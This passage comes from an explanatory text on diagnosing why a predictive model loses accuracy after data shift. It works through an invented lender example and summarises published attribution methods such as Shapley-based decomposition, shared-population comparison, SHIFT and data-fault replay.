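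The next test is to refit the same factors twice, on old cases and on new ones, and measure each formula's error on held-out cases from its own period. If refitting on ample old cases lowers the error on old cases, the original weights were wrong from the start. If it doesn't, but refitting on new cases lowers the error on new ones, the relation between the recorded factors and the outcome has changed. In the campaign example, refitting on the old loans still gives a weight of 4, while refitting on the new ones gives 3. By the earlier formula for the error added by estimating weights, refitting lowers the total error on average once the lender has more than 10 new loans, because chance errors in the new weight then add less than the 1 point that refitting removes.

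Refitting also tests a suspected shortcut. In the earlier example, a refit on loans made after the lender reorganised its branches would give the branch index a weight of about zero. The lender can confirm this by refitting without the index. The index looks essential on the old loans, but on the new ones a refitted formula has the same error with or without it.

Removal tests on old data alone can mislead. When the branch index exactly mirrored savings, a lender that recorded both could delete either one without losing accuracy, and might decide that savings were useless. It would have to delete both together to see that they matter. The tests can even rank a spurious factor above a relevant one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant factors are noisier than the spurious one. If the lender recorded savings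 with errors but the branch index without any, fitting would give savings no weight. Removal tests also cannot identify a forbidden factor, because it may be an excellent predictor. A person has to compare the list of factors with the law, and then look for proxies that replace the deleted factor.

The last test is to add a candidate factor. The lender should judge it on fresh cases, because almost any extra factor lowers the error on the cases used for fitting. With savings added, the error on new loans falls from 8 to 4. If the lender can also find savings figures for its old loans, both periods give weights of 3 and −2. This shows that the relation between losses and the two factors never changed, and that missing savings explain the whole apparent drift. If the old and new weights still differed, either the relation would have changed or another factor would still be missing.

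These tests don't require access to a model's coefficients, so they also work on a language model if the tester alters prompts instead of columns. Refitting is the exception, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### Symptoms and repairs

The errors in the last column of the table come from the invented lender. For the changed equation, the true weight of debt has risen from 3 to 5.

| Fault | What it looks like in use | Test that singles it out | Repair | Harm done by the wrong repair |
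| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken data feed | Misses jump on one date, and a column fills with default or outdated values | Old applications sent through the current software come out with different values | Fix the feed and keep the formula | Refitting to the broken column gives an error of 5.7 instead of 4 |
| Changed equation | Misses slope against a factor, or shift together, in new cases but not in old ones | Refitting on new cases lowers the error, and no candidate factor makes the old and new weights agree | Refit on new cases | Fitting an equal mix of old and new loans gives debt a weight of 4 and an error of 5 instead of 4 |
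| Wrong factor (shortcut) | Excellent test results, then large misses wherever the factor's link to the outcome has failed | The factor's weight falls to about zero in a refit on new cases | Remove it and refit the rest | Deleting the branch term without refitting gives an error of 8 instead of 7 |
| Missing factor | Wide scatter, with no pattern until the mix of cases changes | A candidate factor lowers the error on fresh cases | Record the factor and refit | After the campaign, refitting debt alone gives 8 instead of 4, and dropping debt because its weight is unstable gives 17 |
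| Misweighted factor | The same sloping misses in old held-out cases and in new ones | Refitting on ample old cases lowers the error | Refit on more or better-chosen cases, or add an interaction | Throwing out old loans as outdated and refitting on 20 new ones gives an average error of 4.7 instead of 4 |

A real fault may fit more than one row. The campaign example fits two, and the lender's choice between the two repairs depends on whether it can find out how much applicants have saved.

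### Dividing a loss of accuracy between causes

The six tests identify faults one at a time. Two research groups have proposed methods for working out how much of a known loss of accuracy each change caused. Both methods need outcomes for at least some of the new cases.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to those it directly influences. For the lender, arrows might run from debt to savings and from both to losses. This graph contains three mechanisms that can change separately: how debt is distributed, how savings depend on debt, and how losses depend on both.

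Zhang and colleagues then consider hypothetical populations in which only some mechanisms have changed. Because no data exist for such a population, they reweight the old cases to resemble one. They get the weights by training classifiers to distinguish old cases from new ones, and an old case counts for more if it looks typical of the new population.

Finally, they introduce the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much the error rises when each mechanism changes. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. The averages add up to the total change in error, and a mechanism that hasn't changed gets zero.

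Suppose the lender uses the full formula, 3D − 2S, when the true weight of debt rises to 5 and applicants' average debt rises by one standard deviation. The error goes from 4 to 12. If only the mix of applicants had changed, the error would have stayed at 4, because the formula would still have been right for every applicant. If only the weight had changed, the error would have been 8. The change in applicants therefore adds 0 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, and its share is the average, 2. The change in weight adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its share is 6.

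Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, need no causal graph. They compare the model's errors on old and new cases only where the two populations overlap. If p(x) and q(x) measure how common the factor values x are among old and new cases, the shared population has each x in proportion to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which is large only where both are large. In practice, they train one classifier to tell old cases from new by their factors, and reweight each set towards the cases that the classifier finds hard to place.

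This gives four average errors: on the old cases, on the old cases reweighted to the shared population, on the new cases reweighted to that same population, and on the new cases unweighted. The change from the first to the second measures the effect of having more of the harder familiar cases. The second and third use the same distribution of factor values and differ only in the outcomes, so the change between them measures the effect of the changed relation. The change from the third to the fourth measures the effect of cases that were rare or absent in the old data.

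For the lender whose debt weight and average debt both rose, the three steps are 0, about 4.3 and about 3.7. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) sets out a simpler and common split, which gives a third answer because it changes the mix of cases first and the relation second.

| Way of dividing the rise of 8 | Due to the change in applicants | Due to the changed relation |
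| --- | --- | --- |
| Average over all orders (Zhang and colleagues) | 2 | 6 |
| Comparison on a shared population (Cai and colleagues) | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Mix first, relation second | 0 | 8 |

The three methods disagree because the two changes together did more damage than the sum of what each would have done alone, and the methods use different conventions for dividing the excess. None of them is mistaken, and they would agree if only one thing had changed. A lender should therefore treat a share of 90% as informative but not read much into the difference between 45% and 55%.

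Both methods also depend on which factors the analyst supplies. In the campaign example, if the lender has recorded only debt, both would attribute the entire rise, from 7 to 9, to the relation between debt and losses. If the lender obtained savings data for the analysis, the method from Zhang and colleagues would correctly attribute the rise to the changed link between debt and savings, even though the model doesn't use savings.

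### What the methods found

Cai and colleagues tested this kind of confusion on US census data. They trained a model in West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, leaving out education, and then used it in Maryland, where people are more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 percentage points of the loss to a changed relation, with a standard error of about 1, and about 2 points to the mix of people. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The test was favourable because they knew which factor they had removed, but it shows that recording a factor can repair apparent drift without new training cases from the new place.

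They also trained models on samples with too many young people. When nobody in the training data was over 25, the method attributed 17.2 points of lost accuracy to unfamiliar cases and almost nothing to a changed relation. The repair required new data, and retraining on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When older people were included but underrepresented, giving them more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data.

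In another test, on satellite images, a repair changed the source of the error but barely reduced the total. An ordinary network lost about 7.4 points on later images, nearly all of it from the changed mix. A network trained to make its internal features look alike in both periods lost only 1.7 points from the changed mix, but it lost another 5.3 because the relation between those features and the correct labels had changed. Its total loss was still about 7 points.

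Zhang and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on data from hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on 250 patients from the South. They deliberately made older patients scarce in the training data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. This worked better than adding the 250 Southern patients to the training data or training on them alone.

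Their method depends heavily on the graph. In a simulation where only the relation between a factor and the outcome had changed, the method assigned all of the blame to that relation when given the correct graph, but divided it between both mechanisms when the arrow was reversed. Estimating the weights also takes a lot of data. In a simple simulation where the changed relation's true share was about 0.17, the estimate was typically off by about 0.12 with 10,000 cases and 0.04 with 50,000. Shares estimated from 250 patients could be far off, although a change in age alone is easier to measure than most.

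### Newer methods

Singh and colleagues object that both older methods explain a change in average performance, and an average can hide serious harm to a small group. Their method, SHIFT, needs no causal graph. It first tests whether performance has dropped by more than a chosen amount in any group above a chosen size, because either the mix of cases or the relation changed. If so, it tests which factors could explain the drop.

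SHIFT lists a factor as a possible explanation when the data don't rule it out. With little data, it can rule out almost nothing, so a long list may mean only that the sample is small. Singh and colleagues leave the final choice to a human expert.

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes a fixed order in which lenders can investigate a drop in the KS statistic. This statistic measures how well a score separates defaulters from good borrowers. It is the largest gap, at any one score, between the shares of the two groups that fall below it. The analyst first checks whether chance could explain the drop, then whether the lender's mix of products has changed, and then whether the borrowers within those products have changed. The analyst attributes to the model only the part of the drop that these checks leave unexplained.

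In one of Wang's simulations, the statistic fell from 59.8% to 45.8%, enough to breach a typical limit, because the lender had shifted towards a product on which the score worked less well. Within each product, the score worked as well as before. Weighting the old loans to match the new mix accounted for nearly all of the drop. This check can prevent an unnecessary rebuild, but a drop caused by a changed mix may still be worth repairing, as in the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curve. All of Wang's tests use simulated data, and none includes a broken data feed.

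Leest and colleagues address faults in the data feed for organisations that don't yet know the new outcomes. Their method takes old cases with known outcomes, damages their data in the way that monitoring records show the new data are damaged, and uses only the undamaged columns to reweight the cases to match the new population. Running the model on the result estimates its current accuracy. Running it again without one of the faults shows how much repairing that fault would improve accuracy.

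They measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the customers who leave and raises fewer false alarms. Ordinary reweighting estimated F1 to within 0.01 when customers' behaviour really changed, but its estimate was off by 0.16 when a join failed, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had happened. When data were missing and the population had also changed, the combined method's average error on the music service was 0.07, against 0.10 for reweighting and 0.11 for assuming no change. The combined method was usually the best, but on loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave the best estimate.

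The size of a data fault was a poor guide to its importance. In one simulated week, the join that supplies customer profiles failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting the table of payment types would have helped the most. Leest and colleagues introduced all these faults themselves and assumed in the main tests that monitoring had identified them, so the task was easier than finding an unknown fault in a working system.

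A repair can itself do harm, since a model retrained on shifted data may do worse on the original population. *TRACE* (2026) calculates an upper limit on this decline by adding four terms, including how much the model changed and how far the data moved, and suggests a response when a term is large.

### What the tests cannot settle

Most of the tests can't be run when they would be most useful, because outcomes arrive late. The lender can check its data feed today, but it can't plot the model's errors or refit the model until it knows the losses. It could use missed payments in the first three months as an early sign, but these may be a poor proxy. Methods like the one from Leest and colleagues can partly make up for the missing outcomes, but they replay only the changes that the organisation has noticed. In their twelve-week example, the estimate completely missed a sharp fall in accuracy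 in week 8, when the rate at which customers left nearly doubled for unknown reasons.

Better data do not always reveal the causal structure either. Suppose a factor and an outcome both rise on average. If the factor causes the outcome, the mix of cases has changed, but if the outcome causes the factor, as an illness causes its symptoms, the outcome has become more common. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example where the model's error rises by the same amount in both situations, and point out that observational data cannot in general reveal the direction of causation. Telling the two situations apart therefore requires someone who knows how the records arise.

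Model errors are harder to distinguish from chance in small groups. If a group makes up 5% of 400 new loans, the lender has 20 outcomes for it. With a standard deviation of 2, the average miss typically varies by about 0.45 through chance, so an average miss of 1 looks convincing if the lender already had reason to suspect that group. But a lender that checks 20 groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should expect about one false alarm even if the model is perfect. It can test a suspicious result on later loans, though collecting enough of them for a small group may take years.

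Several faults at once are harder still to diagnose, because they can cancel out. In the earlier example of a lender that used 3D without savings, a fall in the true weight of debt from 3 to 2 made the formula more accurate. An analyst who studied the old loans would correctly find that debt had too little weight there, change the formula to 4D, and raise the error on new loans from 7 to 8. Similarly, in the last week of the music example, updating the outdated listening records would have lowered F1. An organisation should therefore test each repair on recent cases before adopting it and repeat the other tests afterwards, because repairing one fault can expose another that it had hidden.
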